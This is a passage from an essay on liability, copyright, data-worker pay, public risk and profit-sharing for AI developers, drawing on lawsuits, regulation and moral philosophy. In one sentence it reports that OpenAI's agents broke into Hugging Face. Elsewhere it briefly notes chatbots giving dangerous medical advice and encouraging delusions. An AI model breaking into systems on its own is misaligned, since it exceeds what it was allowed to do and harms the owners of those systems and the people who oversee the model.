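The ruling did not establish that Google had done any of this, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The case will not resolve the question either, because the defendants agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it, along with suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. A settlement may reflect a wish to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial as much as the strength of the claims.

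The component argument matters for OpenAI and Microsoft because it can extend liability from an app's developer to its suppliers. But it could also discourage suppliers from helping with integration. If a supplier is liable only if it takes part, Microsoft has a reason to sell the clinic access and leave the integration to others, even though its engineers might have noticed that nobody was checking the answers about drugs.

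### Government claims about safety promises

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states' examples include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of compute for safety research as part of a façade. Iowa makes a separate claim about tests of autonomous agents. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

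The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to an Axios source familiar with the investigation, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency has announced no finding of wrongdoing.

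Legal claims of deception avoid part of the problem of many hands. A government can often win by showing that a company misled consumers, without tracing a particular death to a particular answer. But such claims are better suited to punishing false promises than dangerous products. A company could reduce its legal risk by promising less, which would be more honest but wouldn't make its product safer.

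### European product liability from December 2026

EU countries must bring a new directive on defective products into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It makes manufacturers liable even if no one was careless, but an injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence shows to be likely. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after the December 2026 deadline.

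The text published by Lexaris, a legal database, covers software "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", including cloud software, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But it excludes information, so the rules cover an app that miscalculates a dose but not a medical e-book that gives the wrong one. A chatbot's wrong answer resembles both. The rules are probably best read as placing the defect in the software that produced the answer, but courts have yet to decide.

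Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that makers of defective components can also be liable, as can importers of products made outside the EU. If the clinic were in Lyon, it could count as the manufacturer of the app and OpenAI as the manufacturer of a component. The patient could claim her full loss from either. Microsoft's position is less clear and might depend on whether a court treated it as the importer of OpenAI's model.

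The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to help victims whose claims depend on proving fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, the Act mostly regulates what companies must do before an accident and does little to compensate people afterwards.

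After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The framework would apply to few companies besides the largest developers, and it is unclear whether it would cover an ordinary injury such as the clinic patient's.

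## When profiting from language models is unfair

A company can earn money unfairly without injuring a customer or breaking a law, and it can owe an injured patient compensation even though it earns its money fairly. To judge whether its profits are fair, we need an account of what makes profit permissible.

The usual defence of profit is that both sides gain from the exchange. If a law firm pays $1,000 a month for a tool that saves it $3,000 and costs the developer $600 to supply, the law firm is $2,000 better off and the developer $400. The developer's profit also gives other companies a reason to offer something better. This defence is sound as long as the price covers the full cost of the tool. Authors, data workers and members of the public have all complained that part of the cost falls on them instead.

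### Friedman, stakeholder theory and Heath

In the best-known defence of profit-seeking, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that managers work for the shareholders, so a manager who spends the company's money on a social cause is spending other people's money. But he also argued that managers must keep to the "basic rules of the society", which include both law and "ethical custom". *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2019) cites this passage.

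According to stakeholder theory, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman developed in the 1980s, managers should weigh the interests of everyone the company affects, including staff, suppliers and neighbours. Boise State University's *Who is Milton Friedman* cautions that people may exaggerate the difference between this view and Friedman's. A company that cheats its suppliers and overworks its staff usually loses money eventually, so a follower of Friedman who cares about long-term profit would often treat them well too.

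In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2014) argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition under the right conditions gives people what they want at low cost. Those conditions fail when a company can push costs onto outsiders or when its customers can't tell what they are buying. Heath thinks it is wrong to profit from such failures because this "undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation".

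The three views lead to different conclusions about the delay example from earlier. A month of testing, which no law requires, would cost the company $100 million, save it $40 million in expected losses and save everyone else $400 million.

Friedman's view seems to favour skipping the test and keeping the $60 million. But if developers customarily run this test, or if the company has told customers that it does, skipping it breaks one of Friedman's limits. His argument also depends on what the owners want. People who invest in OpenAI know that its directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, so the directors aren't misusing investors' money when they pay for a test.

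A manager applying stakeholder theory would consider both the $400 million and what users lose by waiting for the model. The manager could defend either choice, because the theory covers whose interests to consider but not how much each one matters.

On Heath's view, the company clearly must run the test. Skipping it saves the company $60 million only because most of the expected harm falls on other people. Heath also thinks companies shouldn't oppose regulation that would correct a market failure, which counts against OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophes.

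Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, objects that real markets are far from the ideal that Heath's rules assume. If every rival skips the test, for example, the one company that runs it may lose its customers to them, leaving the public with less testing than before. *What's the Point of Efficiency* adds that Heath's duties can't bind managers alone, since markets would still work badly if customers and investors exploited the same market failures. A business that knowingly buys the cheaper, untested model would then share the fault.

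These objections make Heath's rule harder to apply, but it still identifies what is wrong with the skipped test better than the other two do. Its main gap is that efficiency doesn't determine who should receive the gains. A perfectly efficient market could still leave a worker with very little, and objecting to that as unfair requires a different concept.

### Exploitation and the stranded traveller

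The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. Suppose a traveller's car breaks down in a desert, and a man drives up with a spare bottle of water that cost him $2 and asks $5,000 for it. She pays and survives.

A man who charges a woman $5,000 for a bottle she needs to survive exploits her, because he uses her desperation to get a price he could never get from someone with a choice. This isn't theft, because she agreed to the price, and he hasn't harmed her, since she would rather be alive and $5,000 poorer than dead. Nor does the unfairness come from inequality. He might be much poorer than she is, and a billionaire who sold her the bottle for $3 would have treated her fairly.

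The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed judging whether a price is unfair by comparing it with the price in a competitive market. If ten sellers had driven up, the bottle might have cost $20, to cover the trip. John Locke reached a similar view in the 1690s. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains that he equated the just price with the market price. In Locke's example, a ship with a spare anchor meets a ship that has lost all its anchors, and he thought the first should charge the same price it would charge a ship that was not in distress.

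The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defends many deals of this kind. The man with the water did more for the traveller than the millions of people who brought her nothing, so it seems odd to condemn him and not them. High prices can also attract more sellers. If a law capped the price at $3, perhaps nobody would drive water into the desert.

One answer is that the seller has a duty the people at home don't have, because he can easily save a life, but this doesn't cover cases where nobody's life is at stake. A more general answer is that people can be free to refuse a deal without being free to make it on any terms. Nobody has to hire a cleaner, but someone who hires one shouldn't pay less because the cleaner's child is ill. Zwolinski's argument is therefore a good reason not to ban such deals, but it doesn't show that they are fair.

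By Wertheimer's test, the developers don't exploit most of their customers. Several companies compete to sell chatbots for about $20 a month, and anyone who dislikes the price can leave.

### Authors whose work trained the models

The authors' complaint has three premises:

1. Developers copied authors' work to build products that they sell.
2. The authors neither agreed to this nor received any pay.
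3. Anyone who builds a product out of other people's work owes them a say or a share.

The factual premises are largely true. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Meta trained its models on books from "shadow libraries", which are websites of pirated copies. Meta had first considered spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers mostly didn't hold the necessary rights and that no organisation could license books for many authors at once. At the time, Meta was predicting at least $460 billion of revenue from generative AI over ten years.

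The premise about owing a say or a share is too broad. A woman who reads 500 thrillers from the library and then writes her own owes their authors nothing, even if she becomes rich. In a 2025 case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared the company's models to such a reader. He wrote that they had trained on books "[l]ike any reader aspiring to be a writer", as Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) reports, and he thought it would be "unthinkable" to make people pay each time they drew on something they had read.

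Critics have found two differences between the library reader and a model. The US Copyright Office pointed out in 2025 that the law doesn't excuse everything people do in order to learn. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) repeats its example that a student may not copy the library's books instead of borrowing or buying them. Skadden's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025) summarises the other argument, that people keep only "imperfect impressions" of what they read, while a developer works from perfect copies.

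The other difference is scale, since the library reader might write one thriller a year. The judge in Meta's case, Vince Chhabria, wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works. The Decoder's *US Copyright Office says fair use does not cover AI* quotes the Copyright Office on the "superhuman speed and scale" of such systems.

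An author's claim depends on what the developer did wrong. If the wrong is taking a pirated copy, the developer could have avoided it by buying the book for $20, and the author would have received a royalty of perhaps $2. If the wrong is flooding the market, the loss could be much larger, but it has little to do with any one author's book. A romance writer who loses $5,000 a year to machine-written novels would lose the same amount if the developer had used ten thousand other romances instead of hers. Other romance writers share her complaint, so a payment for each copied book is a poor remedy for it.

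### What the courts have decided so far

The American legal doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate sites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. AP (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced a first instalment of about 70% for the week of November 23. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) puts this instalment at $2,203.56 per book, which authors with a traditional publisher split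 equally with the publisher by default.

Anthropic's settlement with authors resolves a claim about piracy, though people often describe it as payment for training. The sum is small for the company, equal to about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An author with a traditional publisher gets about $1,100 from the first instalment, which is more than many books earn in a year.

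Meta won its case two days after Alsup's ruling, but only because the authors had presented almost no evidence that its models would damage the market for their books. Judge Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in most cases. He also rejected the argument that requiring companies to pay would stop the technology. If the books are as necessary as the companies claim, he wrote, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders for it".

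The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with a copyright owner. On September 29, 2026, it held that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using the company's case summaries to build a rival search tool, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The court called this an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross's tool didn't generate text, as Center for Art Law (2025) notes in discussing the earlier ruling, so the decision may not extend to ChatGPT. Not all writers welcomed the decision, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

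### The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers have joined the litigation. By November 2026, the publishers claimed rights to 10.8 million works and were waiting for the judge to decide whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). American law generally sets minimum damages of $750 per infringed work. If the publishers won on every work and the court counted each article separately, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, a little less than OpenAI's revenue for one quarter.

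OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the newspaper is suing for "an undeserved payday". Like OpenAI, Microsoft claims fair use, in its case for Copilot (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*), and the US Justice Department has backed both companies (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers replied that the department had ignored the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office's view (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement*, 2026).

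PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) lists, among the publishers' reasons for calling the copying unjustified, that the companies' own experts admit the models didn't need news articles to learn language. This argument makes the copying look unnecessary, but it also weakens any claim to a large share of the profits, since the models would apparently have been nearly as good without the articles.

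The publishers have a better case about what happens after training, when ChatGPT and Copilot can look up a current article and use it to answer a question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. This distinction also seems ethically right, because an answer that repeats this morning's exclusive story leaves little reason to read the original, whereas learning grammar from a million articles doesn't replace any of them. Publishers who depend on Google search also have little power to refuse this use of their work.

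### Licensing deals

Developers now pay for a lot of news. Training is becoming less important in these deals, according to a tracker discussed in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Publishers increasingly sell the right to use their articles in models' answers, and their ethical claim is stronger for that use than for training.

AI developers' payments to news publishers vary widely. News Corp's deal with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year, while OpenAI's agreements with two Indian newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). Microsoft has signed a deal with Nine Entertainment in Australia, and Google has signed deals with CNN and the British publisher Reach. Google has acknowledged paying publishers to use their content in new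 AI features, according to *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (MediaPost, 2026). *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paid no news publisher until its November 2026 agreement with the Associated Press. Condé Nast, which already had a deal with OpenAI, signed one with Meta the same month, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

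These deals weaken the claim that paying is impossible, but they don't prove that everyone could be paid. The law professor Matthew Sag told the court in the Times case that licensing "at internet scale is impossible". *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) also argues that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, isn't evidence of a wider market. That fits the pattern of the deals, in which large publishers with lawyers and fresh news get paid, while a retired teacher whose gardening blog helped train the same models gets nothing. More than 30 owners of American local newspapers, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft instead.

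Developers that pirated authors' work owe them compensation, and publishers have a good claim to payment when a chatbot repeats their reporting. The claim that training itself creates a debt to each author is much weaker, because it is hard to state without implying that people who read library books owe the same debt. A profession that loses its income to a product trained on its work still has a reasonable claim to help from those who gain, whatever the courts decide about fair use.

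### Data workers

Developers also rely on people who write sample answers, compare replies and label offensive text. These workers agreed to the job and receive pay, so their complaint is one of exploitation:

1. The work makes the models more valuable.
2. The workers accept low pay and bad conditions because they have few alternatives.
3. It is unfair to use someone's lack of alternatives to get work on terms that they would otherwise refuse.

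The best-known case is from Kenya. In January 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had hired an outsourcing company, Sama, to label passages describing sexual abuse, torture and suicide, so that a filter could learn to recognise them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Some told Time that the work had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama disputed parts of this account and said that its rate also covered buildings, managers and benefits. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health.

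Zwolinski's defence applies directly, because the workers chose these jobs over others and would have been worse off if OpenAI had sent the work to California. The wage may pass even Wertheimer's test, since many people in Nairobi were competing for jobs and about $1.50 an hour may have been the competitive price.

The defence is less convincing about working conditions. A competitive wage is fair only if people know what they are agreeing to, and someone who has never read hundreds of descriptions of child abuse can't easily predict how it will affect them. OpenAI and Sama were much better placed to find out. Better treatment would also have cost little. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. An extra $3 an hour would have roughly tripled the workers' pay and cost $48,000, and OpenAI had recently received $1 billion from Microsoft.

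More recent evidence shows a wider range of pay. In September 2025 Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who had rated and improved Google's AI answers had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Their main employer, GlobalLogic, paid specialists $28 to $32 an hour, while people hired through other agencies got $18 to $22 for the same work. Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train models, said it paid an average of more than $85 an hour.

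An expert who earns $85 an hour and can return to a law practice isn't being exploited. The Google raters earned well above the American minimum wage, so their complaint is mostly about job security and unequal pay for equal work. The charge of exploitation fits best where the work is disturbing, the workers are poor, and a chain of contractors lets each company say that someone else sets the terms. Outsiders also know least about these jobs, and good recent figures on them are scarce.

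### Risks to the public

The public's complaint covers people who have never used a chatbot:

1. Developers create a risk of serious harm to others and expect to profit from doing so.
2. The people at risk haven't agreed to it.
3. Many of them get little or none of the gain.
4. It is unfair to put others at serious risk for one's own gain unless they agree or share in the benefit.

The developers' leaders have largely conceded that the risk exists. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement that put the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The programme also describes an employee of an AI start-up who thought there was an even chance that AI would end human life. When asked why he kept building it, he said that "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car".

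An obvious objection is that a rule against imposing risk without consent would forbid many ordinary activities. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them. Doctors give medicines that occasionally kill, and patients who overuse antibiotics help breed resistant bacteria that may infect strangers.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This principle explains why driving is acceptable, since pedestrians benefit from ambulances, buses and delivery vans, and many of them drive too. Users of language models are in a similar position. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each gains only $10 a month beyond what they pay, together they gain $120 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualised revenue. Users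 as a group may therefore gain more than the company does, especially while investors cover its losses.

Roughly seven billion people don't use OpenAI's models in a given week. Some benefit indirectly, for instance when scientists find a medicine sooner, but a Bolivian farmer who loses their savings to AI-assisted fraud has gained nothing so far.

The size of the risk matters even more. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 60 million over 50 years. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone in that time amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so anyone who accepts that estimate would have to treat AI as at least as dangerous as all the world's traffic. At 0.01%, AI would be far less dangerous than traffic. In a survey that Ethics Unwrapped cites, more than a third of 2,778 researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10% or more, but nobody knows how to check such an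 estimate. The comparison with traffic also leaves out the difference between many separate deaths and the death of everyone at once, which would leave nobody to compensate.

Developers can point out that a catastrophe would kill them too, so they share the risk they impose on others, as drivers do. But a founder who stands to gain billions has a reason to accept risks that others wouldn't, and most people have had no say in how much risk developers take.

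Driving and medicine also come with controls that language models mostly lack. Drivers need a licence and insurance, and elected governments set the speed limit. A regulator has to approve a new medicine after trials, and the patient can refuse it. The analogy is a good answer to people who think any risk without consent is wrong, but a poor defence of the present arrangements, because developers mostly choose their own limits.

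### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

The complaints so far have been against the developers. Some philosophers, such as Daniel Butt, argue that people who benefit from a wrong can owe something to its victims even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Suppose someone secretly diverts a stream from a village's fields to yours, then vanishes. Your harvest is worth $8,000 more than usual, and the village loses $20,000. You are blameless, but it seems unfair to keep the $8,000 while the villagers bear their loss.

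Critics object that you never asked for the water and shouldn't have to pay for other people's crimes. The usual answer is that you owe only what you gained. If you give up the $8,000, you are no worse off than if the crime had never happened, and you don't have to cover the other $12,000.

The principle applies only if there was a wrong. If training on lawfully bought books is fair, it gives investors no debt to authors. Piracy is more clearly wrong, but Anthropic's shareholders have in effect already paid for it, because the $1.5 billion settlement comes out of a company they own. An investor with 1% bears about $15 million of the cost. An early investor who sold all their shares before the settlement avoided that cost and, under this principle, still owes something. People who bought shares in November 2026 gained little from the piracy, because the settlement was public and they could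 factor it into the price they paid.

The Kenyan case is different because no comparable payment is known. If OpenAI and Sama treated the workers unfairly, OpenAI's investors have benefited from that treatment, since the filter helped make ChatGPT fit to sell. Time reported that about three dozen people did the work. OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion, so its investors could easily pay each of them many times what they earned, and the company could do so even more easily.

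Customers also benefit slightly from these wrongs. If a developer had paid authors $1.5 billion at the start and passed the whole cost on to 100 million customers, each would have paid $15 more. That is roughly the most a customer has gained from the piracy, and it would make little sense for each customer to look for an author to repay. It is simpler to make the developer pay and let it raise its prices.

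### Ways of sharing the gains

Proposals for sharing the profits of AI answer different complaints, and supporters sometimes offer one as if it answered them all.

| Remedy | Authors and publishers | Data workers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Pay those with bargaining power | No help | No help |
| Collective licences or levies | Pay many, but little to each | No help | No help |
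| Tax on revenue or compute | Helps if the government passes the money on | Helps only those in the taxing country | Shares the gain; cuts risk if riskier models pay more |
| Public shareholdings | No special help | Help only those in the owning country | Share the gain, but give the state a stake in growth |
| OpenAI's foundation | Only if it chooses to | Only if it chooses to | Shares the gain as its board sees fit |

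Collective licences could reach the authors whom individual deals leave out. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from a pool of publishers. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that payments depend on how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether the product credits the publisher. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that more than 40 publishers have recently joined SPUR, a separate coalition that is writing standards for how AI companies use and pay for news.

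A compulsory levy would avoid Sag's problem of negotiating with everyone on the internet. Many European countries already charge one on devices that people use to copy music and films, and distribute the money to artists. A 5% levy on OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion would raise $2.5 billion, or $25 per work if divided equally among 100 million works. Authors would get some money but lose the right to refuse, which is what many of them wanted.

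Taxes can raise larger sums, but a tax on profits would collect nothing from OpenAI while it makes losses. In 2021 Altman proposed that large American companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI alone would contribute about $31 billion a year, or roughly $120 for each American adult. The fund would give nothing to people in other countries, who face many of the same risks. A government that owned such a fund would also lose money whenever its regulators delayed a profitable model, so it would have the same conflict of interest that developers have now.

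Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, about ten times what Alphabet earns, so the promise would cost developers little to make now but would do nothing about today's complaints.

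Payments can't fully resolve the public's complaint either. A yearly payment of $120 gives people a share of the gain, but accepting it doesn't mean they agree to the risk. People who object to the risk want it reduced, which the payment doesn't do. A tax that rises with a model's danger, like the insurance premiums Trout proposes, would at least give developers a reason to make the model safer.

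None of these proposals does much for data workers abroad. Developers could help them more directly by requiring minimum pay, limits on disturbing work and independent counselling in every contract, and by checking that subcontractors comply.

OpenAI's charitable foundation is the largest existing arrangement of this kind. Its stake of about 26% in the company would be worth around $325 billion at the latest valuation, before any dilution. That is a far larger share than Google or Microsoft has offered to charity. In October 2025, the foundation initially committed $25 billion to health research and protection against AI risks. However, its board decides who receives the money, so an author or a former Sama worker can apply for help but has no right to it.
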